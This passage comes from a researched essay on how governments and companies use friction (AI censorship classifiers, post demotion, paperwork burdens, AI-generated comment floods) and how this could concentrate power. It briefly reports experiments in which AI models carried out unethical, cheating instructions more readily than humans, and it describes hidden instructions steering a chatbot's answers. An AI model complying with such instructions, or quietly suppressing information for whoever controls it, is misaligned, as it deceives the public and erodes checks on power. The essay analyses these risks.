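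Private owners and elected governments can use the same methods. Elon Musk said he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's chatbot, and Grok's answers soon shifted, apparently because of new hidden instructions. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) cites a US order of July 2025 that bars federal agencies from buying models that incorporate concepts such as critical race theory. The order describes this as protection against ideological bias. It sets conditions for government purchases, whereas China's rules apply to services for the public.

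The main reply is that people need alignment methods for safety. Ball and Hackemann agree and oppose halting alignment research. They point to suicides linked to chatbots with missing or faulty safeguards, and to how a model without safeguards could help terrorists. They also expect reliable control to matter more as AI systems act with less supervision.

They discuss two further objections. A libertarian might want to stop alignment research and welcome jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as a kind of insurance, like VPNs for people behind a firewall. A sceptic might say the danger is exaggerated because a government can simply ban a foreign model and courts in democracies can stop many abuses.

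Ablove and colleagues found that Chinese companies were already censoring chatbots with filters built on fairly old techniques. This supports part of the sceptic's case, because censorship did not have to wait for better alignment. But the filters were often easy to notice. A better-aligned model could deflect a question smoothly from the first word, so the user would not see a half-written answer vanish. Better alignment may therefore do more to hide censorship than to make it possible.

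The dispute is partly about who decides what counts as safe. *The party’s AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains that Chinese policy treats AI safety as part of protecting the state. A national standard requires developers to reject any training data source in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal or undesirable", and to test models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* argues that the definition of safety should include protection from governments.

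The same training can teach a model to refuse a question about explosives or one about petitions. The political effect depends on who writes the list of forbidden requests, whether the public can read it, and whether users can switch to another model.

### Reading meaning instead of keywords

AI can also censor what people write to one another. A keyword filter looks for forbidden words, so it misses a complaint that avoids them and may block a harmless post that contains one. A language model can judge what the whole post is about.

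A leaked dataset shows that somebody in China has been working on an AI model that flags sensitive material. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes the dataset's 133,000 examples, which include a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against corrupt police extorting money from entrepreneurs. Such posts can be sensitive without containing any forbidden word. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that the system sorted material into 38 categories, including culture and sports as well as politics.

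Xiao Qiang, a Berkeley researcher who examined the data and also worked on the study of chatbot filters, told TechCrunch that the data was "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates wanted to use language models for this purpose. But nobody has established exactly where the dataset came from. It is good evidence that someone tried to build such a system, but not that the system was used on a real platform.

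Other evidence shows that companies do use software that analyses meaning. In a report on a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, China's internet regulator credits companies including 360 with improving their "semantic recognition models" to block politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance sell AI moderation tools to smaller companies, according to Ryan and colleagues. Baidu's product checks text, images, audio, video and live streams, and passes difficult cases to human reviewers.

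People still have a role in filtering, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day, of which one in 1,000 is sensitive, and its classifier is right 99 percent of the time. The classifier will catch 99,000 sensitive posts but also flag 999,000 harmless ones. If a reviewer needs five seconds for each flagged post, the work takes about 190 people on eight-hour shifts. Checking every post by hand would take more than 17,000. Keyword filters already spare reviewers much of that work, so AI would save less labor than this comparison suggests.

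Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers. Employers in 2025 were still asking for "political acumen" and a feel for the news, which suggests that classifiers struggle with satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the Party forbids. The researchers expect censorship to depend less on people over time. If it does, a government will need fewer willing censors. Posts now stay up longer at weekends, when fewer moderators are working, and that difference may also disappear.

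### Lower ranking and account scores

A classifier can limit the reach of a post without deleting it, by passing a score to the software that ranks posts. That software can then place the post far down the search results or the comments, or show it to fewer people. The author can still see the post, and may not be able to tell whether it was demoted or was just dull. Researchers who count only deletions would miss these demotions.

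Since March 2022, Chinese law has required recommendation algorithms to follow "mainstream values" and actively spread "positive energy", which usually means praise for Party policies and national achievements. Ryan and colleagues report that Douyin, ByteDance's video app for China, blocks politically sensitive material or lowers its rank before recommending videos widely. A platform can use the same ranking system to promote approved material, combining friction with flooding.

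Baidu's tool can also slow the spread of borderline posts. This is useful when a post's classification is uncertain, because deleting a harmless post may anger its author, while mistakenly limiting its audience will probably go unnoticed.

Some restrictions already depend on who is posting. Baidu and Tencent describe tools that give users risk scores based on their behaviour, with heavier penalties for repeated violations. Tencent's tools can also check group chats and announcements in workplace software. This evidence comes largely from the companies' own descriptions, which show what they offer but not how many users have a high score or how many readers a downgraded post loses.

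### Delays tailored to each person

A risk score is based on what someone has already done. A more advanced system might predict how much inconvenience each person would tolerate to read something, and add just enough to make them give up. None of the evidence above shows any government or company doing this.

The earlier illustrative model shows why it could be effective. In the model's crisis, a government that imposed the same delay on everyone needed a delay of about 21 minutes to keep the informed share below the 25 percent required for a protest.

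Now suppose the government knew exactly how long each person would wait. It could leave the most determined quarter alone, or slightly fewer to be safe, and give everyone else a delay slightly longer than they would accept. The average delay across the whole population would be only about 6 minutes. The site would work normally for the people who cared most, so they would have little reason to complain or get a VPN.

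Real predictions would be much less accurate. People whose patience the system underestimated would still reach the item, and a sudden crisis would make old estimates useless. The most determined quarter might also include the people best able to organise others, and a government would be reluctant to leave them alone.

Mitra and colleagues relay a related warning that search tools and assistants could present information in whatever form is most likely to change a particular person's opinions. A system that tailored delays to each person could work without being persuasive, but it would need detailed records of when people give up. Platforms that track what users watch, click and abandon may already have much of that information.

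## Paperwork, delay and overloaded public institutions

Many public offices already deter people with long forms, waiting times and confusing rules, though nobody has shown that a government tailors delays to each reader. These obstacles are common in democracies and, unlike China's firewall, keep people from things the law promises them, such as health insurance, a vote or a hearing in court.

Paperwork also protects public offices, because the effort it takes limits how much the public can send them. If AI makes complaints, comments and lawsuits almost effortless to write, the people who have to read them may no longer be able to keep up.

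### Three costs of dealing with the state

*Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19* (Herd and Moynihan, 2020) uses the term "administrative burden" for the onerous experiences people have when dealing with government, and divides it into three costs.

- Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. About a quarter of the people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US payment to low-paid workers, do not receive it, partly because many have never heard of it.
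- Compliance costs are the forms, documents, travel and fees. People can claim the tax credit only by filing a tax return, even if they owe no tax, and about 57 percent of claimants use a tax preparer. Preparers receive about 5 percent of all the money the programme pays out, which gives them a reason to want the process to stay complicated.
- Psychological costs include stress, stigma and loss of autonomy. In a survey of people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them, 27 percent said they would not apply. Nearly half of those gave reasons such as not wanting others to know they were poor.

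All three add to the cost *k* in the earlier model of a reader's choice. Lack of interest explains unclaimed benefits less convincingly than it explained why the Beijing students ignored foreign news, because a benefit can be worth thousands of dollars to the person who misses it. Like the firewall, the burden is regressive, since the paperwork is hardest for people who have little education, money or time, or who are in poor health. These are often the people the programme exists to help.

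### A monthly report in Arkansas

In June 2018, Arkansas became the first US state to add a work requirement to Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. People aged 30 to 49 had to work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or qualify for an exemption such as pregnancy or disability. Those without an exemption had to report their hours every month on a website that was unavailable after 9 p.m., according to KFF Health News' *Study*. Anyone who missed three months in a year lost their insurance. By December, the state had removed nearly 17,000 people.

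Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, measured the effect of Arkansas's work requirement by surveying 5,955 low-income adults in Arkansas and three other southern states by telephone, before and after the requirement began. They took the change among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, subtracted the change among other age groups in Arkansas, and then subtracted the same difference in the other states. This removes any trend that affected the whole state or the age group everywhere.

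The share of the target group with Medicaid or similar subsidised insurance fell by 13.2 percentage points (plausible range 3 to 23), and the share with no insurance rose by 7.1 points (plausible range 0.5 to 14). The direction of both insurance changes is much more certain than their size. Employment did not change significantly.

Nearly 97 percent of the target group had already met the requirement or should have been exempt before the policy took effect, so most people who lost their insurance probably lost it because of the reporting. A third of those covered had heard nothing about the policy, and only 49 percent of the people the state had told to report did so regularly. The most common reason people gave for not reporting was that they believed they did not meet the requirement. Only 22 people in the survey gave this reason, but their other answers indicated that all of them did meet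 it. Another 32 percent of those who did not report had no internet access.

Monthly deadlines can turn a small nuisance into a large risk. Suppose people lose their insurance if they miss at least three monthly reports in a year, and each person has a 10 percent chance of missing any given report, independently of the other months. About 11 percent of people would then lose their insurance within a year. If a confusing website raised the monthly chance to 20 percent, about 44 percent would lose it, four times as many.

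Officials disputed the study. A spokeswoman for the state's Medicaid programme told the Los Angeles Times, in *Arkansas’ Medicaid work requirement left people uninsured without boosting employment* (2019), that a proper evaluation would let the policy continue and follow people over time. Alex Azar, then the US health secretary, told the Senate that only 1,452 of the 18,000 people removed had reapplied, which he said suggested that the rest had found jobs with insurance.

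Azar's argument is weak. The rules barred people from returning until the next calendar year, so they had only a short time to reapply before he spoke, and some may not have known they could. Sommers and colleagues also found no significant rise in employer insurance. After a federal judge halted the policy in March 2019, most of the coverage losses reversed within the year, which would be surprising if most of these people no longer needed Medicaid.

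### An extra mile to the polling place

Distance makes voting harder, but its effect is hard to isolate because people who live near a polling place may differ in other ways from people who live far away. *Polling Place Location and the Costs of Voting* (Bagwe, Margitic and Stashko, 2026) therefore compares neighbours on either side of the boundaries between voting precincts, who are alike in most respects but may have to travel different distances to vote. It uses about 14,000 boundaries and the records of more than 15 million registered voters in Pennsylvania and Georgia for the 2018 elections.

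Each extra mile to the polling place reduced the likelihood of voting in person by 2.8 percentage points in Pennsylvania and 1.4 points in Georgia. Among the quarter of Pennsylvania voters who lived closest to their polling place, an extra mile reduced the likelihood by 7.7 points, but there was no clear effect on the quarter who lived farthest away. Transport probably explains the difference, since an extra mile is a much bigger obstacle to someone on foot than to someone already in a car.

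In Georgia, anyone could vote by mail without giving a reason, and people who lived farther from their polling place did so more often, so distance had no clear effect on overall turnout. Pennsylvania required an excuse for a postal vote at the time, and turnout fell as distance increased. Unlike substitutes for foreign news, which help a censor, a postal ballot helps voters because it gives them another way to exercise the same right.

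Estimates from other studies range from no effect in North Carolina to much larger effects in cities. *A Precinct Too Far* (Cantoni, 2020) estimated that an extra quarter of a mile to the polling place reduced the number of ballots cast by 2 to 5 percent in nine municipalities in Massachusetts and Minnesota. In non-presidential elections, the effect was three times as large in areas with many minority residents. Bagwe and colleagues found similarly large effects in Philadelphia and attributed most of the disagreement between studies to real differences between places.

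These effects are far smaller than the firewall's, but a few points can decide a close election if mainly one party's voters have to travel farther. Pennsylvania's polling places do not seem to have been placed to cause this. Half of them were within 0.4 miles of the spot that would have maximised turnout, although moving them to the best existing buildings could have raised turnout by about 5 points.

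### Careless and deliberate burdens

The same form can result from malice, neglect or kindness. Jordan Kyle, a former analyst at the US budget office, distinguishes these causes in *When policymakers add administrative burdens while expanding access*, an essay for Moynihan's newsletter. Kyle writes that some burdens come from "benign neglect", meaning small design decisions whose effects nobody considered. Others come from "hidden politics", in which officials deliberately use paperwork and waiting times to limit access.

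Kyle adds that application forms can also grow long through attempts to help more people, a cause that critics often overlook. Food stamps began in 1964 with a fairly simple income test. Lawmakers later let applicants deduct certain expenses, such as older people's medical costs, so that the programme would reach people whose income before those expenses was over the limit. Each deduction helped some people but added a question to the form and a document for applicants to find. Over decades, these additions made the application very long, though nobody intended to keep people out.

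Florida's unemployment insurance is closer to a case of deliberate friction. Herd and Moynihan report that by 12 May 2020 the state had paid just over a quarter of the 1.9 million people who had applied since mid-March, when the pandemic began to close businesses. The governor said that the system, which he had inherited, was meant to put "pointless roadblocks" in people's way until they gave up. Senior officials rarely describe the method so plainly, though he was under criticism and had a reason to blame his predecessor.

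If officials learn that a carelessly designed form excludes thousands of eligible people and they keep it anyway, the burden becomes at least partly deliberate. Their response to the evidence may therefore reveal more about their intent than the form's original design does.

The main defence of these burdens is that checks prevent fraud and keep public money for the people who need it. Herd and Moynihan accept that a programme for poor people must check who is poor. They object when the burden is out of proportion, noting that overpayments make up 5 to 6 percent of food stamp spending, while about 20 percent of eligible people receive nothing. States have to report improper payments to the federal government but not the share of eligible people who miss out, so officials face more pressure to reduce overpayments, even though they are the smaller problem.

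Overpayments may be low because the checks work, so a fairer test would be to compare how many ineligible people an additional check catches with how many eligible people it removes. Arkansas's requirement does badly on that test. The state counted 27 percent of the people under the rule as non-compliant in August 2018, but the survey by Sommers and colleagues suggests that only about 4 percent were neither exempt nor doing enough of the required activities.

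### When submissions outnumber readers

Public offices can also suffer from too little friction. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, describes two ways AI could cause this. The first is "congested bureaucracy". Writing a public comment, an appeal or a records request has always taken effort, which kept the number within what staff could read. AI removes most of that effort, but officials still have the same number of hours, and the law often obliges them to process whatever arrives.

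The second problem, which they call "epistemic flood", affects anyone who has to establish what is true, including journalists and election officials. In January 2024, calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The recording cost very little to make, but tracing it took an investigation across several states. As with flooding on social media, even true material uses up attention, because somebody must check it to find out whether it is true.

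Congestion can appear suddenly when submissions exceed what an office can read. Suppose an office can read 1,000 submissions a week and receives 900, so it has no lasting backlog. If AI raises the number to 1,200, an increase of a third, the backlog grows by 200 each week.

| Weeks after the increase | Unread submissions | Wait for a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | about 1 day |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2 weeks |
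| 26 | 5,200 | 5 weeks |
| 52 | 10,400 | 10 weeks |

If submissions fell back to 900 a week after a year, the office could read only 100 submissions from the backlog each week, and would need two more years to clear it. A short campaign can therefore slow an office down long after the campaign ends.

The office could use software to reject AI-written submissions, but detection is unreliable. Suppose that 300 of the 1,200 weekly submissions are fake, and that the filter removes 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly removes 5 percent of the genuine ones. That leaves 885 submissions, so the queue stops growing, but the office ignores 45 genuine submissions every week. The filter also cannot tell a fake citizen from a real one who used AI to write clearly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that offices under this pressure will add "floodgates", such as more complicated forms or paid priority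 channels, which restore friction for everyone and hurt people with few resources most.

The draft gives a mechanism and examples but does not measure how many offices are close to their limit. In one example, which did not need AI, activists sent local election offices so many requests for public records after the 2020 US election that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. Records requests normally help citizens hold officials to account, but a flood of them can leave staff less time for those that would reveal something.

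### Comments from people who never wrote them

US agencies must consider public comments when they make rules, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

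About 8.5 million of the fake comments the FCC received on net neutrality came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry, and about 7.7 million came from a single college student, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Together they produced roughly 90 percent of the fakes. Arbel (2021) reports that the industry's contractors had copied real people's names, and that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. The number of fakes does not show whether the comments affected the FCC's decision, but it makes the comments almost useless as a measure of what the public wanted.

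Agencies were flooded with letters before ChatGPT, so AI is not necessary for this. Officials can group a million copies of one letter and read it once, but AI can word each letter differently, so that they appear to come from a million people who each took the trouble to write.

A case in southern California shows how hard such letters are to check. In June 2025, the region's air quality agency voted on fees to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that the agency's agenda items usually attract only a handful of comments, but this one attracted more than 20,000 opposing messages through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing letters. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5.

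The agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about their message. Five replies are too few to establish how many of the 20,000 messages were false. Checking every message at ten minutes each would take one person about 20 months of full-time work.

The article's title overstates its evidence. It is unclear how the campaign used AI. Besides the messages, the board faced a federal prosecutor's threat to sue and opposition to the rules from almost 40 local governments. The consultant who ran the campaign said it had informed residents about the costs and made it easy for them to object. CiviClick's chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people, so genuine replies from about 4 percent of them would be enough to explain the number of messages. State politicians have asked for an investigation, according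 to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules.

### More people in court without a lawyer

Better numbers come from the US federal courts, where people can sue without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For years, people represented themselves in about 11 percent of cases, but the share reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. People without lawyers filed 41,490 cases that year, nearly double the earlier average, according to The Decoder's article *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*.

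The increase came in cases that rely on formulaic documents, such as consumer credit disputes, but not in more complex ones. This is what one would expect if AI was the cause, since chatbots are good at filling in a standard complaint. The cases also take more work, because each now includes more motions, formal requests that a judge has to decide, as 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* reports.

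*The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found nearly the same increase and also checked the complaints for signs of AI. In two broad categories where self-representation had risen sharply, it flagged 13.9 percent of recent complaints not written on a standard form, after adjusting for false alarms. About a third of recent self-represented cases would not have been filed at the old rate. The flagged share is less than half of that, so either the method misses much AI use, such as asking a chatbot for advice, or AI is not the only cause of the increase.

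The flagged complaints came disproportionately from people suing for the first time. They were more likely than others to end in dismissal, and the study found no improvement in win rates. These results don't show that AI weakens a given case, because the new cases may be worse on average if AI lets people file who would otherwise have given up. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that people without a lawyer still very rarely win, so it is unclear whether they have gained greater access to justice.

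### When both sides have AI

Public agencies can use the same technology to reject claims, ask for more documents and send warnings. Such automation predates chatbots. Indiana's automated benefits system made many errors and led to large falls in enrolment, according to Healthcare Economist (2025), which cites a review by Herd and Moynihan. An agency that once had to pay an official to write every request for a missing pay slip can now send thousands, and each one is another requirement that an eligible person might fail to meet.

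For citizens, AI should help most with learning costs. A chatbot could have told the 22 people in the Arkansas survey that they did meet the requirement. It can also reduce some compliance costs by filling in forms and drafting an appeal, but it cannot produce a doctor's letter or a missing birth certificate. It would have done little for the people who failed to report because they had no internet access. An agency could therefore cancel out much of this help by demanding things that software cannot supply.

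To illustrate what might happen when both sides automate, suppose an agency wrongly denies 10,000 claims a year and a tribunal can hear 2,000 appeals a year. If the claimants use AI, the share of them who appeal rises from 10 percent to 50 percent. If the agency uses AI too, its wrongful denials double.

| Who uses AI | Wrongful denials | Appeals | Hearings | Share of denied people heard | Yearly growth of the queue |
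|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0 |
| Citizens | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 3,000 |
| Agency | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 0 |
| Both | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 8,000 |

When both sides use AI, twice as many people need a hearing as before AI, a denied person is no more likely to get one, and the queue grows by 8,000 a year. This happens because the tribunal's capacity limits the number of hearings, and neither side's software increases that capacity.

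Delay helps whoever benefits from the arrangement that applies while people wait. If a denial stands until somebody overturns it, the agency saves money every month. If an agency must read the public's comments before it can act, delay helps those who prefer the existing rules, such as a company facing a new regulation. Money also still matters, because a company can hire a platform with a database of half a million potential supporters, while a person with a chatbot has only one appeal and faces a US$405 filing fee in federal court.

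Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues explain why using AI to speed up the tribunal's decisions may only shift the problem from making decisions to checking them. Lawyers can question an official under oath, but the reasons an AI system gives may not be the ones that produced its decision, and trade secrecy can keep outsiders from examining the system. People also can't review millions of decisions one at a time, and if another AI system reviews them, somebody still has to check that system. Without a reliable account of why an agency denied a claim, claimants have little to argue against, even in a well-written appeal.

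The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly covers the citizens' side of this contest, and judges disagree about how to respond to the surge in AI-assisted filings by people without lawyers. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, has called it "an existential threat to the federal courts", according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*. The law firm reports that a growing number of courts have warned people without lawyers that they could be penalized for using AI. These warnings are the kind of floodgate the Toronto-led draft predicts, and they may deter careful users as well as careless ones. Sherman's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* describes other federal judges who want courts to change how they manage cases and offer safe tools instead of restricting access.

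## How friction could lead to concentrated power

An overloaded court harms the people waiting for a hearing, but a backlog does not by itself give anyone more power. Friction concentrates power only if some group can direct it, benefits from it and escapes the institutions that would normally stop the group. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly requires anyone who claims that concentrated power will end in catastrophe or permanent disempowerment to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

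A threat model does not have to be a forecast. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) points out that when NASA considers how a space mission could go badly wrong, it looks for failures plausible enough to explore and does not try to prove that one will happen.

### The chain

A group gains control over information channels or AI systems and uses them to make its actions difficult to follow. Its opponents then fail to coordinate, the checks on the group lapse, and the group uses its freedom to gain more control.

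| Step | What it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control over channels or AI systems | Ownership or legal authority, and few alternatives for users | Strong for governments such as China's, indirect for companies |
| Moves become costly to follow | Delay, clutter, vague answers or paperwork around the right subject | Strong that small costs deter people, weak that anyone uses them to gain power |
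| Opponents fail to coordinate | Critics who cannot reach the public or learn how many people agree | Good theory, few direct tests |
| Checks lapse | Courts, legislatures, auditors or voters who act too late or not at all | Case studies, none of which isolates friction |
| Further control | A way to turn the lapse into new powers, money or data | Plausible arguments, no measurement of the whole loop |

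Private control over AI is already fairly concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. But customers can switch between the three, and a large market share is not evidence that a company is hiding anything.

The argument is weakest in claiming that friction makes it harder for people to coordinate. The students in Chen and Yang's study were no more likely to report joining protests after reading censored news, so friction may not have been what kept them from protesting. The East German study that linked protests to pastors' personal ties supports the argument better, but it is not about how hard information is to get.

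*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) provides the best evidence on how checks lapse. It traces six AI systems from conception to use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The researchers expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in varying combinations. Users often ignored procedures meant to keep a human in charge. Security agencies ran centralised systems with little formal oversight, while fragmented systems spread responsibility so widely that it was hard to hold anyone accountable. The researchers chose systems with enough public documentation to study, so their findings do not show how common these failures are. They also chose tools for surveillance, policing and information control in general, so the study does not isolate the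 effect of friction on oversight.

For this process to reinforce itself, the group has to use its control over information to gain other kinds of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls the power to decide what counts as fact "upstream" because it amplifies the others. Hadshar expects the influence to run both ways. It is easier to take money and office from people who cannot see what is happening, and whoever takes over a government or leading company can then control more of what people see.

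The full sequence of five steps is less likely than any single step. If each step had an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the full sequence would have a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent each, it would have a 3 percent chance. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they could rise each time the sequence repeats, because a group that has completed it once controls more channels the next time.

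*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI-driven centralisation of power at 18 percent, with a plausible range of 12 to 25 percent. That category includes unequal access to AI's benefits and covers every route to centralisation, so the likelihood of such harm by the route through friction could be far lower.

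### An autocracy without its clerks

A hypothetical ruler employs 5,000 commentators and censors, many of them in district offices. AI takes over their work, and the ruler keeps 50 people to supervise it. The following year a dam fails and kills several hundred villagers.

In earlier disasters, some censors had relatives in the area and were slow to delete posts. This time, software lowers the ranking of posts about the dam within seconds. Chatbots give the official death toll and direct people to a donation page, and feeds show football fans more football. People in three valleys want an inquiry, but those in each valley believe the others have accepted compensation. Nobody takes the matter to the national auditor, who had questioned the dam's contracts. In the spring, the ruler merges the auditor's office into a ministry. Few people notice, and no independent official reads the contracts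 for the next dam.

A smaller staff also makes leaks less likely, and outsiders know about the Zhanggong emails only because of a leak. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking documents in a given year, independently of the others. With 5,000 employees, the chance of at least one leak is more than 99 percent. With 50, it is about 5 percent.

The calculation somewhat overstates the ruler's advantage. Each of the 50 supervisors knows far more than a district clerk did, so a single defector could reveal the whole system. The ruler also needs human police if the villagers march on the capital. This ruler was in power from the start, so the scenario is about keeping and extending power rather than winning it.

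### A government that bans nothing

In one hypothetical case, an elected government buys one company's AI system to handle benefits, public contracts and requests for official records. The government closes no newspapers and obeys every court order. When a parliamentary committee asks about the contract, the government sends it 40,000 pages, nearly all irrelevant. One researcher would need about eight months to read them at two minutes a page, but the committee has only ten weeks to decide whether to renew the contract. The post of chief auditor stays vacant because the government keeps changing the selection rules. Most voters use the company's chatbot, which describes the contract accurately but so vaguely that few ask a second question.

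Parliament renews the contract. By then the officials who ran the old system have left, and only the company understands the new one. No future government can cancel the contract without interrupting benefit payments, so voters cannot remove the company by electing a different government.

Every step has an innocent explanation, such as thoroughness, a difficult recruitment or a cautious chatbot, and in most real cases that explanation would be right. The steps would still concentrate power if they led to small lapses that accumulated and that a later government could not easily reverse.

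*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains why a legislature may fall behind in such a contest. The US executive branch runs more programmes than Congress or the courts, so it has more opportunities to use AI. Congress also has many members with different interests, which makes it harder to act decisively against a president. The executive branch is already using AI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that a federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial. These numbers measure how widely agencies are adopting AI, but not whether any of these uses weakens oversight.

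### The people a ruler needs

Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model to behave, calls this need for cooperation a "natural check" on illegitimate power. If enough people refuse, a power grab becomes difficult or impossible. Advanced AI could remove the check by doing the work of the people who might have refused.

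*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader version of the argument. States need their citizens' taxes and labour as well as their obedience, which gives even autocrats some reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. The paper compares a future state that lives off AI profits to today's oil states, which depend less on their citizens and can use oil revenue to buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

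People sometimes call this need for cooperation friction too, as when an official slows down an order by asking for it in writing. This kind of friction protects the public by making it harder for rulers to act, whereas friction used as a method of control makes it harder for the public to learn and act. AI could reduce the protective kind while increasing the controlling kind. In the invented autocracy, for example, the software that buried posts about the dam also replaced the clerks who might have been slow to bury them.

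Reluctant officials can obstruct a lawful reform as easily as an unlawful order, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic delay is an appropriate check on a government. In the United States, such delay may matter more than the law suggests. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) applies the argument to the presidency, and DiNapoli (2026) quotes Rozenshtein's view that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional".

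South Korea provides an example of people obstructing a leader's orders. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Just Security recounts that lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, and that the assembly voted to demand an end to martial law within two and a half hours. Yoon had ordered the military and police to drag lawmakers out, according to I-CONnect, but martial law ended six hours after it began. The vote alone would not have guaranteed this, since a South Korean president had ignored a similar resolution in 1952.

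The case also shows the limits of relying on people. The national police chief helped carry out Yoon's orders, and Newsday reports that the Constitutional Court removed the chief, who clearly knew they were unlawful, for doing so. Still, some human officials will hesitate to obey because they may have to answer for it afterwards, a deterrent that doesn't apply to software because a court cannot punish it.

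Experiments suggest that AI models are also less likely than people to refuse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people delegated tasks where cheating paid. AI models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Cheating in an experiment is very different from firing on a crowd, so the result is only weak evidence about what AI would do in a coup.

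Developers can try to train models to refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic also writes Claude's rules and trains the model, and could change both. One model's refusal also achieves little if operators can proceed without its help, as they apparently did in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi.

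The stakes are highest for weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was needed to avoid worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could allow for the kind of human disobedience that helped in the past. Generals will be reluctant to adopt a weapon that can refuse orders, because it might refuse orders it should follow.

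### Objections and replies

AI can also help citizens by removing much of the friction that comes from volume and complexity. The committee in the invented democracy could have a model read all 40,000 pages in an afternoon. But the model can't find a document that the government left out or fill the auditor's post. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that people in power are better placed than the public to use AI for their own ends. They have the data, the budgets and the authority to decide which systems an agency uses. That advantage shrinks if good models are cheap and anyone can run them, so whether friction leads to concentrated power depends heavily on who has access to which AI systems.

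Rival elites have even more reason to resist. Hadshar expects people with power today to fight hard to keep it, and friction is poorly suited to stopping them because they can afford lawyers, analysts and private sources. The strongest counterargument is that elites usually need other people's support, and friction can isolate them even when they are well informed. An opposition leader who knows everything about the contract still has to interest voters, and a general who distrusts the president has to find out which other generals agree. This argument is weaker for rivals who own a large company or command troops, since they can act with far fewer allies. Such rivals may also want to seize the group's tools for themselves, which would change who holds power without dispersing it.

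Friction also tends to fail in a crisis, when people are eager to learn what happened. The group's best answer is to make its important moves in quiet periods. For example, merging an auditor's office into a ministry attracts little attention in normal times, and when a crisis comes, the official who could have explained it is gone. This strategy fails if the crisis comes early, while the courts and the press can still respond.

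### Why authoritarian AI makes mistakes

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) objects that autocrats face a "calibration dilemma" even if the technology keeps improving. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for labelling someone a risk. A low threshold flags innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. Better data cannot remove this dilemma, because real threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials manipulate the numbers by which their superiors judge them.

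An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10 million internet users are organising against the government.

| Threshold | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Other users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 100 | 500,000 |
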